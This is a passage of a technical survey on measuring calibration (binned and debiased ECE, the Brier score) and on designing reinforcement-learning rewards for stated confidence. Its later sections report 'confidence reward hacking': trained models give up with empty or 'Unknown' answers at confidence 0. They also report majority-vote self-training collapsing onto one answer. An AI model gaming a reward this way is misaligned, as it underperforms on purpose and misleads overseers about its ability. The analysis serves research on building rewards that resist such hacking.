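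Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible inputs, unbinned ECE jumps only where a model gives exactly the same confidence to inputs with different chances of being right. To break such ties, they propose *logit-smoothed ECE*, which adds random noise to the log-odds of each confidence before measuring the error, and they prove that it has no jumps. On three standard image datasets, its values were nearly identical to those of binned ECE for a range of networks, whatever the number of bins. They conclude that the jumps may not be a problem in practice, though they say their evaluation is far from comprehensive.

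The choice of bins probably matters more for some models than for others. On the two smaller image sets, ECE stayed nearly the same between one bin and 100. With one bin, ECE is just the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. These networks must therefore have erred mostly in one direction. The network that Kumar and colleagues tested had already been recalibrated, which tends to remove the overall bias and leave smaller errors in both directions. That may be why the choice of bins mattered more there. Training against a calibration measure would leave a model in a similar position. Language models that state round numbers such as 0.8 also produce many exact ties, often on a bin boundary.

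### ECE as a loss

The slope of ECE determines how training on it would change a model's confidences. In a bin where average confidence is above accuracy, raising any one confidence by a small amount $\delta$ raises ECE by $\delta/N$, whether that answer is right or wrong. Training would therefore lower every confidence in the bin equally. The Brier score has a slope of $2(c-y)/N$ for an answer with confidence $c$ and outcome $y$, so training on it would raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. The slope of ECE also doesn't reflect the jumps at bin boundaries, because it describes only changes that leave every answer in its bin.

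Training also computes the loss on small batches, where confidence and accuracy can differ widely within a bin by chance. With 128 answers spread over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.11, while a calibrated model that always states 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.035. Giving every answer the same confidence would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.07, more than many models could gain by becoming better calibrated.

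Roelofs and colleagues warn that training on naive calibration estimates is potentially flawed when batches have fewer than about 1,000 examples, and they cite earlier work that used batches of 128. They base this warning on simulated bias rather than training runs. The warning is also too broad, because the losses they mention include the Brier score, which is an average over answers and is therefore unbiased on a random batch of any size.

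Researchers have built differentiable substitutes for ECE so that they can include calibration in the training loss. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes one that adds the gap between average confidence and actual frequency for each class in a batch to the usual loss. It works like ECE with a single bin per class, so errors at different confidence levels can cancel, and a model that gave every case the same probabilities would satisfy it if those probabilities matched the class frequencies. The usual loss therefore has to train the model to tell cases apart. Lane also repeats an earlier survey's advice to train with a proper scoring rule, which avoids this problem.

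### Removing the chance part

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones. If a bin has a true gap $g$, the expected square of the measured gap is exactly $g^2 + p(1-p)/n$, so one can estimate the second term and subtract it. With absolute gaps, the amount that chance adds depends on the size of the true gap. Subtracting 0.038 from every ECE would therefore overcorrect the scores of models with large true gaps, where chance adds almost nothing.

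The debiased estimate of the squared calibration error is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}^2=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and every bin needs at least two. Meteorologists introduced this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues showed how much it saves. For a given relative precision, the number of answers needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{M}$ rather than with $M$.

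On the test with 460 easy and 140 hard questions right, the ideal report has a gap of 0.02 in both bins, so its uncorrected squared error is 0.0004. Subtracting the correction, 0.00015 for the easy bin and 0.00040 for the hard one, leaves an average of about 0.00012, so most of this calibrated report's apparent error is removed. For the original report, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.20, the correction only reduces the squared error from 0.0213 to 0.0210, because almost all of that error is real miscalibration.

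A perfectly calibrated model has an expected debiased error of zero whether its confidences are spread out or all at 0.5, so bunching them together no longer lowers the expected score. Individual estimates can be negative. Averages over several tests should include the negative values, because replacing them with zero brings back an upward bias.

Roelofs and colleagues compared this debiased estimator with one of their own, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Their estimator had about 30% less bias on average in simulations of the real classifiers, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. Both beat the usual method, and all the binned estimators did better with bins of *equal mass*, which hold equal numbers of answers, than with bins of equal width. Image classifiers give most of their answers with very high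 confidence, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty.

None of this prevents errors in the same bin from cancelling. In the example with confidences of 0.6 and 0.8 in a shared bin, the debiased estimate is still about zero.

### A procedure

1. Choose the bins before seeing the results. Equal-mass bins are a good default, with boundaries set on a separate sample of answers. If the model states only a few distinct values, give each value its own bin, so that nothing can cancel.
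2. Simulate perfect calibration. Keep the model's actual confidences, mark each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and compute ECE. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the average and the range next to the measured ECE.
3. Compute the debiased squared error with the same bins.
4. Report an interval for it.
5. Repeat the calculation with fewer and with more bins.

The simulation shows how much ECE chance alone would produce. For 1,000 answers spread evenly over 15 bins, about 95% of simulated values would fall below 0.05, so a measured ECE of 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration. Lane describes a more general version, *consistency resampling*, which draws outcomes from an estimated calibration curve. Lane also notes that a test with enough data will reject perfect calibration for any real model, so the size of the error matters more than whether it differs from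 zero.

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by redrawing the test answers with replacement many times. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) finds that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. One reason is that each redraw carries over the chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the original sample and adds new ones.

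Their own interval starts from a debiased estimate, which equals the formula above when each bin has a single confidence value. The estimate's random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a miscalibrated model but like $\sqrt{M}/N$ for a calibrated one, so the method computes both spreads. It builds the interval from the spread for a miscalibrated model, adjusts it to exclude negative values, and adds zero if the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for the calibration error itself.

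The theory behind this interval assumes that confidences cover the whole range and that every bin keeps gaining predictions as the test grows. A model that outputs only a few round numbers doesn't fit these assumptions, so simulation is probably safer. For the ideal report in the running example, simulated estimates would typically vary by about 0.0003, and the measured 0.00012 is well within that.

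Repeating the calculation with more bins helps to separate cancellation from chance. If ECE rises but the simulated average rises just as much, the increase is probably chance. If the debiased estimate also rises by more than its uncertainty, real errors were probably cancelling out within the wider bins. Under a rule from Sun and colleagues, ten times as many answers call for about 2.5 times as many bins when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly. The rule doesn't give a starting number, but Lane cites a study that used cross-validation to choose 14 bins for 5,000 data points, which is close to common practice.

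For small samples, Lane recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score alongside any binned measure, because binned measures can vary a lot. The root Brier score is an upper bound on the root-mean-square calibration error, but often a loose one. For the ideal report it is 0.39, although the true calibration error is zero. It is therefore more useful for comparing reports on the same answers than for estimating how miscalibrated each one is.

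## Rewarding calibrated confidence without rewarding wrong answers

When the answer is already fixed, a proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score for stating its true confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, which can change the answers as well as the stated confidence. A model can then get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An attempt with a 90% chance of being right, and a stated confidence of 90%, has a worse expected score of 0.09.

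*Beyond Binary Rewards* tried rewarding calibration alone. It took a model with 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all zero.

An answer that is sure to be wrong scores well if the model gives it low confidence, so training on the score alone makes such answers more common. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a smaller model on the Brier score alone and, separately, on the logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy did not exceed 0.03% on any of four datasets.

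### How heavy the calibration penalty can be

The natural remedy is to reward correct answers as well. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and training subtracts $k$ times the Brier penalty from both. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected reward is

$$p - k\left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

The best choice of confidence is still $c = p$, which leaves

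$$V(p) = p - kp(1-p) = p(1-k+kp)$$

A surely wrong answer with confidence 0 earns exactly 0, so an honest attempt is worth making only if $V(p)$ is positive.

| Chance of success | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | Brier penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

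With $k = 1$, the best expected reward is $p^2$, so the more likely answer always earns a higher reward. With $k = 2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5, so giving up earns a higher reward in that range. For any $k$ above 1, giving up earns a higher reward when $p$ is between 0 and $1 - 1/k$.

In the running example, the model is right on 90% of 500 easy questions and 30% of 500 hard ones. With $k = 2$ and honest confidence, its expected score is 360 points on the easy questions and −60 on the hard ones. If it gives up on the hard ones, it scores 0 on them and keeps the 360.

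| | Honest attempts | Giving up on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, $k = 2$ | 300 | 360 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |

No calibration measure in the table gets worse, and two improve a lot. The Brier score and AUROC reveal uninformative confidence when two reports describe the same answers. Here the answers have changed, and both measures give better scores to the model that no longer tries to answer correctly.

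The limit of $k = 1$ is safe but leaves little incentive to improve on hard questions, because $p^2$ is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when only correctness counts. With $k = 0.5$ it adds about 0.029. However, a smaller $k$ also weakens the incentive to state the right confidence, since the loss from misstating it is $k(c-p)^2$.

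### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses $k = 1$ and calls the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $c$. The reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one.

The paper's proof covers other scoring rules too. Let a right answer earn $\lambda$, and let the calibration penalty be $S(c,1)$ after a right answer and $S(c,0)$ after a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

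$$V(p) = \lambda p - pS(p,1) - (1-p)S(p,0)$$

A small rise in $p$ affects $V$ directly and also through the confidence that goes with it. The second effect is zero, because $c = p$ was already the best confidence to state. The slope is therefore

$$V'(p) = \lambda - \left[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\right]$$

and $V$ never falls if the bracket is at most $\lambda$ for every $p$. For the Brier score the bracket is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough. For the logarithmic score, which charges $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, the bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. This grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward is enough.

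If the penalty is bounded, some correctness reward is large enough, but a given reward may not be. Twice the Brier score is bounded but can reach 2, so a correctness reward of 1 is too small to ensure that a correct answer scores at least as well as a wrong one.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer some of the questions, so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer. They trained another version on mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone.

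| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (separate models) | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

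The gain on HotpotQA is real, because AUROC rose along with calibration, but it is smaller than the fall in ECE suggests. Always reporting a confidence equal to RLCR's accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's score is 0.21, about a tenth lower. RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar datasets is still high, at 0.21. In mathematics, a separate classifier that judged the correctness-trained model's answers matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78, but it required training and running a second large model.

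The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

The constant-confidence artifact also appeared on one of the unfamiliar datasets, CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Every method answered about 90% of these questions correctly. The correctness-trained model gave confidences of 85–100% on all datasets, so it looked well calibrated on this one by coincidence.

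### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues generalise the result to rewards in which the bonus for correctness can also depend on confidence. A right answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, where both functions have continuous slopes. They call a reward *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

1. *Interpretability*: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
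2. *Proper scoring*: for every chance of success $p$, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$.
3. *Best effort*: the expected reward with honest confidence, $V(p) = pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, rises with $p$.

A weak version of the conditions allows ties and flat stretches. A reward for correctness alone, which ignores confidence, meets only this weak version. Interpretability is redundant because proper scoring implies it.

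The reward must favour best effort because a model can always make itself less accurate. A model that could be right 80% of the time can lower its accuracy to 40% by answering half the questions with gibberish. If honestly reporting a confidence of 0.40 then gets a higher reward than honestly reporting 0.80 did, training will favour the gibberish.

Their theorem turns the conditions into a short test. A reward is weakly non-hackable if and only if there is a function $h$ with

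$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}, \qquad h(c) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the strict version holds.

The proof has three steps. Honesty can be best at every $p$ only if $pf'(p) + (1-p)g'(p) = 0$, which rearranges to the equation for $h$. The expected reward then changes with the stated confidence $c$ at the rate $(c-p)h(c)$, so if $h$ is negative, the reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and then falls. Finally, the slope of $V$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, which is smallest near zero because $f$ rises and $g$ falls, so it only needs to be checked at zero.

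Someone who already has a proper scoring rule needs to check only that a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. If the reward is correctness minus $k$ times the Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition is again $k \le 1$. With $k = 2$, a right answer at confidence 0.10 earns −0.62 and a wrong one earns −0.02.

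With $k = 2$, the best expected reward falls until $p = 0.25$ and then rises, returning to zero only at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.40$ it is −0.08. Improving to $p = 0.45$ raises it to −0.045, and giving up altogether raises it to 0. Since gradual improvement and giving up both raise the reward, the result of training may depend on which one the model happens to try.

### When training exploits the flaw

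Tan and colleagues trained three small open models: Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four datasets, Qwen 3 (4B) on two and Gemma 4 (E2B) on one. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. Each question in HotpotQA-Modified is missing two randomly chosen source paragraphs, which are sometimes the ones the model needs. The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy after training with each reward. The labels "easy" and "hard" are the paper's.

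| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath-103K, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.323 | 0.419 | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.657 |
| Brier only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.312 | 0.398 | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.650 |
| Correctness and 2 × Brier | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.651 |
| Correctness and log | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.647 |
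| Correctness and 0.19 × log | 0.314 | 0.426 | 0.627 | 0.209 | 0.654 |

The doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by more than half on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. The log penalty did more damage, which is also consistent with the theory, because giving up earns more expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below about 0.65, compared with 0.5 under the doubled Brier penalty.

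The other datasets fit this explanation less well. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, so giving up should have earned a higher reward on many of them, but doubling the Brier penalty barely changed its accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, it gave up on every problem, including some it could probably have solved.

One possible explanation is that a model early in training cannot tell which questions it will get right, so it applies one strategy to the whole dataset, and average accuracy determines which strategy earns more reward. Assuming the difficulty groups are equally large, average accuracy after correctness-only training was 0.68 on BigMath, 0.66 on HotpotQA, 0.45 on DeepMath-103K and 0.42 on HotpotQA-Modified. Accuracy survived on the first two datasets, where the average is above both thresholds, and collapsed on the last two, where it is below both.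 This explanation is only a guess from four datasets and one model, and it uses accuracy at the end of training rather than the start. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

A larger model was less vulnerable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also trained the 7B model with a correctness reward and a log penalty, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier penalty. A collapse as broad as the 3B model's would have lowered this accuracy, but a habit of giving up only when a paragraph was missing might not have, because the test questions kept both needed paragraphs.

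The same 7B model did collapse under the log penalty on a simpler task, where it saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log penalty, it answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. If the model has a 0.344 chance of being right and reports that as its confidence, its reward under the log penalty is about −0.30 on average, so answering −1 was the better choice.

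The prompt made giving up easy to discover. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model produces, so if a model never gives a hopeless answer with very low confidence, training cannot reinforce that behaviour, even if the reward favours it. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe, because a flawed reward can still fail with another model, dataset or prompt. Checking whether $f(0) \ge g(0)$ takes a minute.

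The log penalty can also be repaired. Tan and colleagues allowed only 101 confidence values, from 1/202 to 201/202, which limits the penalty for a right answer to $\ln 202$, or about 5.3. They then multiplied the penalty by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, so that a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state. With this reward, the model stayed about as accurate as with correctness-only training on every dataset.

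### Rewards from abstention thresholds

Another way to build a safe reward starts from a model that can decline to answer. Under a rule that Tan and colleagues take from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$ for a chosen threshold $t$. Answering has an expected reward of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

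which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 leads the model to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones, while a threshold of 0.2 leads it to answer both.

A reward with a single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a reward equivalent to the 0.5 threshold, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The researchers then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Accuracy was 62.1%, the same as for RLCR, but ECE was 0.31.

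Using many thresholds at once solves this problem. A stated confidence of $c$ can count as a decision to answer at every threshold up to $c$ and abstain at every higher one. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, these integrals are $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward. Weighting every threshold equally gives $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. They prove that every weakly non-hackable reward is a mixture of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. The mixture is safe because at each threshold the model either abstains and earns 0 or answers with an expected gain that grows with $p$, and an answer that is certain to be wrong never earns more than 0.

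Tan and colleagues also describe how to encourage abstention below a chosen confidence $a$, by subtracting $f(a)$ from the reward for right answers and $g(a)$ from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to the RLCR reward, this changes the best expected reward from $p^2$ to $(p-a)^2$. If abstaining counts as a wrong answer with confidence 0, it earns $a^2$, which is more than an honest attempt earns whenever $p$ is below $2a$. With $a = 0.30$, the model would therefore gain by abstaining whenever $p$ is below 0.60. An explicit abstention option with its own threshold avoids this problem.

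### Overconfidence and underconfidence

All strictly non-hackable rewards have the same best policy, but they charge different amounts for departing from it. If the true chance of success is 0.70, a model that states 0.90 or 0.50 loses the following expected reward:

| Reward | States 0.90 | States 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
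| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The second and fourth rewards come from two families that Tan and colleagues designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence. A model that is unsure whether it will succeed will tend to err in the direction the reward penalises less. The trained models' confidence mostly followed this order, and the models trained only on correctness were the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K, where many responses had an invalid format.

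Someone more worried about overconfidence than underconfidence might therefore choose the Brier-log hybrid, but it can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.29 on hard problems with this reward, compared with 0.42 when rewarded only for correctness, and the drop was even larger on the easier groups. The hybrid meets all the strict conditions, so the drop did not come from an incentive to fail. A possible cause is that the hybrid's best expected reward is only about $p^2/2$ when $p$ is small, half that of RLCR, which gives the model little incentive to improve on hard problems.

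### Training confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that correctness and calibration should not share a reward. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often correct, the training updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Lowering the model's average confidence means making its confident responses less likely, and many of those are correct.

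This is consistent with the proofs about non-hackable rewards, which concern the policy that earns the most reward in the end, while Ma and colleagues describe the first steps away from an overconfident model. Their calculation also treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, but raising an overconfident model's accuracy would narrow the gap between the two.

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward updates only the confidence, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up on the answer. The two parts still share the same network, so updates to one can affect the other indirectly.

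Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, confidence stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR, with similar calibration. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%. On MATH-500, which is much easier, both scored 90.2%. RLCR also lost accuracy in programming, where it solved 26.7% of the tasks on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.0% for correctness-only training and 31.4% for DCPO.

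Because of the flat part of $p^2$, one would expect accuracy to fall mainly on hard problems, even if the model never gives up. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest a loss of accuracy, but a smaller one. In nine of ten comparisons with Qwen 2.5, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training, by at most about two points.

The last row of the table isolates the effect of the separation, but it is not conclusive evidence against RLCR. DCPO's confidence reward is the negative absolute gap between stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. The unseparated version presumably combined this reward with correctness, so RLCR's Brier penalty might have done better.

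DCPO's target reduces the exaggeration that an absolute gap rewards, because it combines whether the response was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If the two have equal weight and the model is right 30% of the time, the target is about 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right then scores best by stating 0.15, instead of the 0 that would score best if the target were correctness alone.

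*Beyond Binary Rewards* provides evidence against training for correctness and calibration separately. The researchers took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. The Brier score of 0.24 was no better than giving every answer the same confidence would have scored.

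The two experiments differ in timing as well as in reward. DCPO trains answers and confidence together, while the other model learned to state its confidence only after its training for correctness had finished, when it was already highly overconfident. Its poor result may come from that starting point rather than from the separation. None of the three papers tests a Brier reward applied only to the confidence while the model is still learning to answer, which would decide the matter.

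## Using a model's agreement with itself as a reward

Every reward in the previous section requires the correct answer to each training question. Those answers are expensive to produce for hard problems, and nobody knows them for unsolved ones. Majority-vote training doesn't need them, because it rewards a model for agreement among several of its sampled answers to the same question. The property it is meant to improve is still correctness. The next section covers rewards based on probability rules across questions.

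### Majority-vote training

Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question, for example 32.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample whose final answer matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded samples more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues call this self-rewarded training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which applies the same reward to the test questions without using the correct answers.

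A majority vote is often more accurate than one sample. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The majority of 31 samples is then right about 87% of the time. Training on the vote teaches the model to give the majority answer on its first attempt.

How much this helps depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. If training continued until every sample agreed with the initial most common answer, accuracy would equal the share of questions for which that answer was right. Suppose that in the running example the model has a 0.90 chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 0.30 chance for each hard one. If its mistakes on a hard question are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.10, so the right answer is the most common and accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 1. If one wrong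 answer instead has a probability of 0.40, the right answer loses the vote and accuracy would fall to 0.50, although the reward reaches its maximum in both cases.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, come close to testing this limit. They trained a small mathematics model with majority voting on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Single-sample accuracy on these problems rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, just below the 50% limit.

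### When the majority is wrong

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the best response to a majority-vote reward under this penalty. It multiplies the probability of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the majority answer starts with probability $q$, it ends with

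$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

A model might give the right answer to a question with probability 0.35 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.45 and 0.20. With $\beta = 1/3$, each round multiplies the weight of the more likely wrong answer by $e^3$, or about 20.

| | Wrong answer A | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
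| Before training | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| After one round | 0.943 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.89 |
| After two rounds | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

In one round, agreement rises from 0.37 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 35% to under 4%. If answer A had been correct, agreement would have risen by the same amount, but accuracy would have risen from 45% to 94%. A rise in agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

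Training also makes the right answer hard to find by sampling. Before training, 32 samples almost certainly include it. The chance drops to about 70% after one round and 6% after two.

In practice, each update moves only part of the way to the new distribution, and a vote among 32 samples would at first pick the right answer about a quarter of the time. But the penalty is usually much weaker than in this example. Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, at which the optimal policy puts almost all the probability on the majority answer. If the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, that probability tends to 1, as He and colleagues prove.

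### Agreement rises and accuracy collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems without using their answers. Each update used 16 problems and 32 samples per problem. They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the correct answers, and tested both on problems outside the training data, taken from three sets of American mathematics contests.

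At its early peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. On two of them, MATH and a collection of 919 older contest problems, it matched the peak accuracy of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of training with correct answers.

On DAPO, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy from training with correct answers kept improving slowly. As accuracy collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

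Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself leaves a definition gap, because answers can agree without being correct. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Its samples would all agree, so every one would earn the full reward.

The three-answer example explains only part of what happened. In that example, training pushes each question towards its own most common answer, so different questions could keep different answers, but in the experiment one answer took over almost everywhere. The timing also suggests that the explanation is incomplete, because at 16 problems per update, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had been through the dataset once. Whatever pushed the answers together must have carried over from one problem to another.

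### Initial beliefs and the size of the dataset

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On DAPO, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They also tried four other label-free rewards, all based on the model's confidence in its own text, and tuned the main training settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

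The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, probably because it scores only final answers and gives no direct incentive to change the wording.

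The model's initial beliefs mattered more than the settings. He and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on 25 single problems, using one of the confidence rewards instead of voting. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. How long the rewards stayed accurate also depended on the model's earlier training. The share of rewards that matched the correct ones fell to almost zero by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a version with extra training in reasoning.

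With the number of updates fixed at 600, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. These results support using the reward at test time, when the set of questions is often small. On the 40 problems of a 2023 contest, the model's accuracy rose and stayed up.

Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers was correct and agreement was still rising. Accuracy on other contest problems still improved. They cite earlier work that attributes such early gains to learning the expected answer format, which would not require correct labels. An early gain on a test set is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers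 are correct.

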